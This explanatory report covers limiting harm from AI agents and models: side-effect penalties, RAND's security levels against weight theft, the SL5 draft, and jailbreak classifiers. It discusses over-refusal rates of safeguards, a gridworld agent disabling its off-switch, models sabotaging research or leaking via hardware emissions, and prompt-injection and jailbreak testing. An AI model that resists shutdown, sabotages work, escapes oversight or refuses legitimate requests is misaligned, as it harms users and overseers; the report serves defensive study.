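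The three-hour discovery time is the least reliable of the three numbers, because the bank enforces the other two while discovery depends on people. If the trouble starts at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent has 64 hours and can lose $128,000. A thief might also choose to steal slowly, since one false payment of $200 a week attracts little attention and costs $10,400 a year if nobody notices.

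Instead of relying on the assumption, the office could have the bank suspend the agent's access every three hours unless a person renews it. The payments would then stop on Saturday even if nobody was watching. The rule helps less during the working day, when a busy bookkeeper may renew the access without checking.

An irreversible action can break the bound, because the calculation assumes that the harm stops when the agent does. The $6,000 covers only payments the agent makes itself. Suppose the agent can also edit supplier records. In one action it could replace the largest supplier's account number with a thief's, and the staff might go on sending money there for weeks after switching the agent off. Leaking the supplier list also takes only one message, so a limit of ten an hour would not prevent it.

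### Penalties inside the agent's objective

Some researchers have tried to build the limit into the agent's objective instead. Their work mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to penalise it for knocking over a vase. Since nobody can list every such side effect, the researchers looked for a general penalty on disturbing the world.

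Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as its state had the agent done nothing. They measure this distance by "relative reachability", which averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. A simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline, would penalise both equally because it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change.

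Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this to "attainable utility preservation", which measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Future rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are

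penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the result does not depend on the units of the auxiliary goals.

For example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck, reduces one of them to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the push subtracts 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2, from a task reward of 1. If a detour around the corner changes the two values by only 1 in total, it subtracts about 0.03, so the agent does better by taking the detour.

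Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. A run passed if the agent achieved the best available outcome without the side effect.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
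| Disabling its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The successful version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without that model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Penalising gains matters in the off-switch test because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

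The choice of baseline caused much of the trouble. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may collect its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back to break, since it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

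Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, but it can fail to penalise damage that doing nothing would also cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because if it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway.

Both methods were also hard to scale up. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex game for testing side effects, concluded that both methods needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

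*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in that game, which has billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal. On one task the agent avoided 61% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 11% more reward. On another it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it avoided 37% but earned less reward.

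The weight on the penalty is also hard to set. In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended its chance to achieve any other goal. In the larger game, a heavy penalty made the agent stop moving. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the idea to language-model agents by adjusting the weight after each observed failure, but they consider their method less suited to very rare catastrophes.

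A learned penalty does not bound damage the way a payment cap does, because an agent will accept the penalty whenever the task reward is large enough. The agent can also make serious mistakes before it has learned to avoid them. The 2020 paper itself warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

### Harm through permitted actions

No limit prevents harm done entirely through actions it permits. The office agent could pay a registered supplier $180 for goods that never arrived, or send a customer a polite email with the wrong delivery date. It could also do nothing and leave the electricity bill unpaid, because a monitor can block bad payments but cannot make the agent send necessary ones.

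Permissions can also become dangerous after someone grants them. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found a way to extract customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. According to O'Reilly, the data went to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, so the platform allowed the transfer. Salesforce's registration of the domain had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

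### What the limits cost

The payment limits behind the $6,000 bound also restrict legitimate work. Ten payments an hour of up to $200 each allow at most $2,000 an hour, and the loss cannot exceed that rate multiplied by the time to discovery. Halving the rate halves the possible loss, but also halves what the agent can do for the business. Discovering the problem in half the time reduces the possible loss just as much without restricting the agent, although someone has to do the checking.

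Limits interfere least with useful work when they remove access that the job never needs. If the agent can pay only the accounts of registered suppliers, and cannot edit the register, it cannot pay the stranger's invoice, and ordinary business is unaffected. Shah and colleagues expect that organisations can restrict AI systems more tightly than employees, because AI systems can be more specialised. General-purpose agents benefit less, since almost any access may turn out to be useful. Sandboxes can also make a system less efficient, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025).

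An office can calculate the bound without estimating how often its agent fails, but it needs that estimate to decide whether the limits are worth their cost. Suppose the $200 ceiling sends 20 larger invoices a day to the bookkeeper, who spends three minutes on each. At $30 an hour and 250 working days, that costs $7,500 a year. If a serious failure would otherwise empty the account, the limits save $194,000 each time one happens, so they pay for themselves if the chance of such a failure is above about 4% a year. If the office thinks the risk is much lower, it might raise the ceiling to $500, which would let the $480 invoice through but raise the maximum loss to $15,000.

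## Engineering analyses of protection against state attackers

The office can cap what its agent spends, but it has no control over the model's weights, which are stored in the AI company's data centre. A thief who copies them gets the model for a fraction of what the developer paid. RAND (2024), which introduced SL5, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copied model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

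Engineers start from what a state attacker could probably do and work out which defences a data centre would need. They cannot test those defences by staging a real state attack, and records of past break-ins would mislead them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How RAND built its security levels

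The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, security reports and official guidance.

RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then collected possible ways to steal weights and searched for a real attack that had used each one. A method stayed on the list if RAND found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret. The final list has 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

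| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
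| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion |

The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. If a method scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND put the defence against it into the security level for that class. Eight methods scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

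The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. Expert opinions were similar on ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but varied widely on physical access, supply chains, spying and the abilities of the top states, which separate SL5 from the lower levels. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew the answer for attacks specific to AI.

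### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Regular updates, multifactor login, least privilege | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, logs of sensitive access, outside reviews | None specified |
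| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, joint approval of sensitive access, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, integrity tests of staff | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

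The largest change at SL3 is that the company stops trusting its own staff by default. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL4 the company also stops trusting software for the most critical checks and moves them into hardware.

The number of layers doubles to eight because RAND assumes that state attackers know of many flaws that defenders have yet to discover. RAND offers no measurement of whether the eight layers would fail independently. Its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to roughly the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

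RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. The levels also address only the theft of weights, so an organisation could meet SL5 and still run a model that somebody had poisoned during training.

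### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. The task force is a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which means that it keeps the wording of each control and fills in the details for a particular use. One control, for example, is to use diverse technologies for components that the organisation chooses. The overlay specifies the encryption devices on links between sites and requires at least two in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

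The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. By comparison, NIST's (2026) outline for one of its own AI overlays assumes a moderate-impact system.

Thiergart and colleagues start with what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their 43 controls are therefore only part of the eventual standard, and most of the rest will come from existing rules for classified systems. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

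The main intended user is a company close to automating its AI research. Such a company would earn more and more from using its best models internally, so it could afford to cut them off from the internet. The SL5 network has no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by the models run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

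The buildings follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret material. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. The racks in an enclave have their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth, partly because an advanced model might be able to send covert messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

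Employees fall into five tiers. Only those in the highest tier may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The company repeats background checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against state attackers, and leave open whether governments will have to help.

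The company must hold outside data, including training data, in a separate staging area, where software screens it for hostile content and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing detector is sufficient against a sophisticated attacker. Isolating the network offers little protection against a poisoned document that the company itself brings in.

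This version has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, and expect defences against states to cover much of the problem. That is plausible for escape attempts, since shielding and isolation work the same way whoever sends the signal, but less convincing for sabotage. Background checks cannot screen a model, and a model can subtly spoil the experiments it was asked to design using only the access its job requires. Later versions will probably address this threat more directly.

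### A cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues also require every weight enclave to have an impact limit, a physical cap on how fast data can leave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if nobody notices a theft.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the only link out of the enclave carries at most 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. Copying them out would take

10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

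Over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits a second, the same theft would take about 13 minutes. With the cap, defenders have almost four months to notice it, and the thief would have to fill the entire link throughout, crowding out all legitimate traffic. A thief who used only 1% of the capped link's capacity to avoid notice would need about 32 years.

The bandwidth limit is practical only where the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. At 100 kilobytes a second, the link carries roughly 20,000 tokens of English text a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by summarising results inside it.

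RAND's experts disagreed about limits of this kind in 2024. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different sites in mind, since a cap that barely affects a research enclave would shut down a busy chatbot.

A thief can also shorten the 116 days. Compressing the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, which loses some quality, reduces the copying time to 29 days. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap, a thief could take a tenth of the weights from each in under 12 days. Disks are another way around the cap. The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, so the guards have to make sure that no other disk leaves the building. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed a figure for the cap.

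A small secret, such as a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method, would pass through in half a second. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to this kind of knowledge, which they consider much harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Such knowledge is also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, that could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication.

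### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the weights during the calculation by running it inside a "trusted execution environment", an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. Even an administrator with full control of the computer should see nothing useful.

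The owner of the weights also needs to know what software is running on the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The owner checks the signature and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if the software is the approved version. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic applies the technique both to hide users' data from the company that runs the service and to hide the weights from whoever operates the machines. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the technique as promising for models with dangerous capabilities when used as one part of a larger security system.

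RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step for protecting model weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found important gaps in 2026. Commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, but a state with an agent inside the building could carry one out. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw in that area could undermine the security of both chips.

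Attestation has a more basic limit. It proves which program is running, but the approved program may contain a flaw. Operations that are harmless one at a time can also leak data in combination, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Some information escapes without any software fault, for instance through how long a calculation takes, so RAND's SL5 calls for every calculation to take the same time.

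New hardware may come late. In *Part II* of a study of verifiable controls on AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that a change built into the chips would take one to four years of redesign, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, which adds up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the SL5 draft appeared, the change would have finished spreading between late 2029 and early 2034. The estimate is only loosely relevant to SL5, since Petrie and Aarne studied somewhat different features and a single secure site doesn't have to wait for every old chip to disappear. But a target of 2028 still leaves little room for delay in design.

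### Secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that would run finished models but not train them. Training a frontier model requires enormous data flows and constantly changing software, both of which are hard to secure.

The design divides the system into strictly separated zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes control traffic between zones. These devices physically limit data to one direction, for example with an optical cable that has a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. This restriction resembles Bell and LaPadula's one-way rules for classified files, except that no software error can reverse it.

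The zones communicate through protocols, which are exact rules for what messages may look like and when a zone may send them. RAND wants engineers to prove mathematically that these protocols meet their specification, a process called formal verification. This is feasible only for simple systems, so the design leaves out every feature the facility does not need.

Even with diodes, a facility that answers questions must send the answers out, and an attacker can try to hide stolen data in them. A proof covers only what the specification describes. If the specification's writers forgot that power consumption can reveal information, the protocol could be provably correct and still leak data that way.

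RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such a site unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that builders could start today with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND had called SL5 unachievable, and the site's narrower purpose probably explains much of the difference. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so the claim still needs testing.

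### What armed forces require of their own AI

Its own public documents suggest that even the US military, the organisation one might most expect to have solved these problems, is at an early stage.

The security framework that the U.S. Congress ordered in December 2025 must weigh costs against benefits. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the Department of Defense must write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors. The framework will then bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the department. A neighbouring section of the law, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. It also required a report on threats and countermeasures by 31 August. These provisions set deadlines and procedures but are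 not evidence that any particular measure works.

The department's research agency, DARPA, is trying to produce such evidence. Researchers have fooled military-style AI many times, but mostly in simulations or controlled tests. DARPA concludes that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme is assembling a red team, which will attack equipment under more realistic conditions to find its weaknesses. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in DARPA's account that nobody has a well-developed way to do this for systems already in use.

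The test equipment includes a self-driving ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to give the red team varying amounts of information about the equipment, which should show how much its security depends on secrecy.

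AFCEA, a military communications association, describes a schedule of four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. DARPA's public material so far covers the programme's aims and plans rather than findings about any fielded system.

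The US Army's Project Griffin would let AI agents read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. An Army official quoted in the article worries that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another way in. An office that uses an AI agent to handle invoices faces the same risk, though the Army's network is a more attractive target.

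### Whether any site meets SL5

No published evidence shows that a site meets SL5. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that current best practice at AI companies falls short. Inspectors cannot yet certify a site against the SL5 Standard, because the draft covers only part of what SL5 requires. As worded, it would have a company's own chief security officer approve the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that would provide meaningful assurance.

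The case for each individual measure is stronger than the case that all of them together would stop a determined state. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods RAND lists, so a defence against each has an obvious purpose. Judging the combined defences depends on expert opinion, and the experts disagree. RAND assumes that capable states have methods missing from its list.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) try to depend less on such lists. Before considering specific threats, they identify the losses that a data centre must avoid and use them to guide basic choices, such as how connected the site should be and how many people need to be inside. This approach may protect against methods nobody has thought of, because a room without people has no insiders to use them. It still depends on the designers having listed all the important losses.

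Realistic attacks would be better evidence than either kind of analysis. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with the full range of techniques a state would use, including break-ins and undisclosed software flaws. These would find weaknesses that commercial testers cannot. But a failed attack does not prove that a system is secure, as Anderson's panel observed in 1972.

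### Cost, speed and feasibility

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot sites for running models. He argues that the government should pay for much of the work because AI companies bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on its own would also fall behind competitors that did not. This is a good argument for public funding in general, but it doesn't show that the facilities are worth their price, because Nevo doesn't estimate how much they would reduce the chance of theft.

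Researchers also object that isolation slows them down, because they could not freely install software, work from home or train one model across several enclaves. Nevo replies that the country should build "optionality", which means developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This partly answers the objection, since development alone doesn't slow anyone's research. But activating the tools would still slow it, at a time when competition may be fiercest and a company will be most reluctant to pause.

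Waiting is also risky, because nobody can take back stolen weights. A six-month activation period is short enough only if the company recognises the danger at least six months before a thief succeeds. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Some of RAND's own experts believe that the most capable states will get in regardless of the defences. This is the hardest objection to answer, and no available evidence refutes it. Even if it is right, many of the same measures would stop criminals, disgruntled employees and less capable states, which are far more numerous. RAND advises companies to have mature controls at one level before they spend heavily on the next. The exceptions are items that take years to prepare, which a company in a hurry may have to start while it is still working on the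 earlier level.

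## Experiments on safeguards in and around the model

An isolated data centre may keep the weights away from a foreign state, but it doesn't change how the model answers a dangerous question or responds to an invoice with hidden instructions. To control the model's responses, AI companies rely mainly on probabilistic safeguards, some trained into the model and others run as separate checks on its input and output. A jailbreak costs far less to attempt than a state break-in, so researchers can pay hundreds of people to attempt one and measure how often they succeed.

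### Training a model to refuse and to rank instructions

Language models first learn to continue text of every kind, including text that helps with a crime. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, people or another AI model following written principles compare several answers to the same request. They prefer a refusal if the request is harmful and a useful answer if it isn't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The model then tends to refuse harmful requests, but it may not refuse one that looks unlike the training examples.

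*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much refusal training achieves alone, using a random tenth of the prompts that paid testers wrote to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, compared with about 14% for a model with it. A classifier on the input reduced the rate to 2%, and a second one on the output reduced it to 0.5%.

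The comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage, because the testers were attacking a model that already had it. Refusal training probably works much better on people who simply ask for something harmful.

Newer models do not always refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve either defence or attack, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

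Refusal training does little to protect the office with the invoice agent, because paying an invoice is a harmless request. The agent has to distinguish whose instructions to follow, so developers train models to rank instructions by source, typically with the developer's first, the user's next and those in outside content last. In a training example, the user might ask for a summary of a document that contains an order to do something else. The model earns a reward for writing the summary and ignoring the order. As with refusals, the model learns a tendency that may not extend to attacks unlike those in training.

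### Classifiers and probes

A classifier, usually a language model itself, scores text for harmfulness, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests, so the share of attacks blocked means little without the share of innocent requests blocked at the same threshold.

A probe is much simpler. As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

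score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, and training sets the w's and the constant b so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

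### How Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers

A company that wants to block weapons advice needs many examples of it to train a classifier, and would rather not collect them from real criminals. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, generated the examples in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
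2. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples to add variety, and a language model wrote new jailbreak attempts.
4. The researchers trained two classifiers on all this material and on a pool of ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer.

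The output classifier has to work on unfinished answers, because users see the text as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. If a new danger appears, the researchers can add a category to the constitution and generate new training data.

### The 2025 test and its price

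Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that 183 actively took part. The testers knew how the system worked. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field.

The focus on universal jailbreaks rests on the assumption that a novice needs reliable help with many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, but only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. The calculation is also less relevant to an attacker with some expertise who needs help with only one step.

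A language model graded each answer against answers from an unguarded model, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well. The testers filed 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours of work. No report succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

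Most of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak but had benefited from a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

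The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power.

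The good results therefore come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, but the more practical version was tested only with automated attacks.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found attacks that got past the older design because it classified prompts and answers separately, and each could look harmless without the other. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

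To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the better one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't refuse anyone, so the first stage can afford to be oversensitive. If the first classifier costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

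of what the second classifier would cost on all traffic. Three-quarters of that goes on the first stage, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe.

Training the probe raised a problem. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. A probe that learned from every token equally would start to treat such openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the alarm. They then give each position t a weight in training that depends on its averaged score z:

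weight(t) = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If an answer had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe therefore learns almost entirely from the passage it scores as most harmful. If the answer was harmless, the high score incurs a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe and a classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did, and worked better in combination. This is some evidence that layers fail more independently when they work in different ways. However, the researchers chose the weights that gave the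 best result on those same exchanges, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

For each design, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
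|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most certain result. The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model if the separate classifiers add about 24%, as the affordable version did in 2025.

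The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final design were no better than the separate classifiers, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between these two designs could easily be due to chance. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

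The paper exaggerates the improvement by comparing the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two-classifier design.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An average rate of one in 2,000 barely affects the general public but could be a nuisance in a chemistry department.

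Anthropic now uses similar safeguards to decide who may use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. As a result, legitimate security researchers presumably have more of their requests refused.

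### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Many researchers test a defence on a fixed list of attacks from earlier work. If sᵢ is the chance that attack i succeeds, the test measures the average:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An attacker can use only the best attack available. If a mail filter stops 499 of 500 malicious invoices, its measured failure rate is 0.2%, but anyone who finds the invoice that gets through can keep sending it and succeed every time until the office updates the filter.

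The attacks on the list are also old. They worked against earlier models, and developers may have used these or similar attacks to build the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and changes it based on the result.

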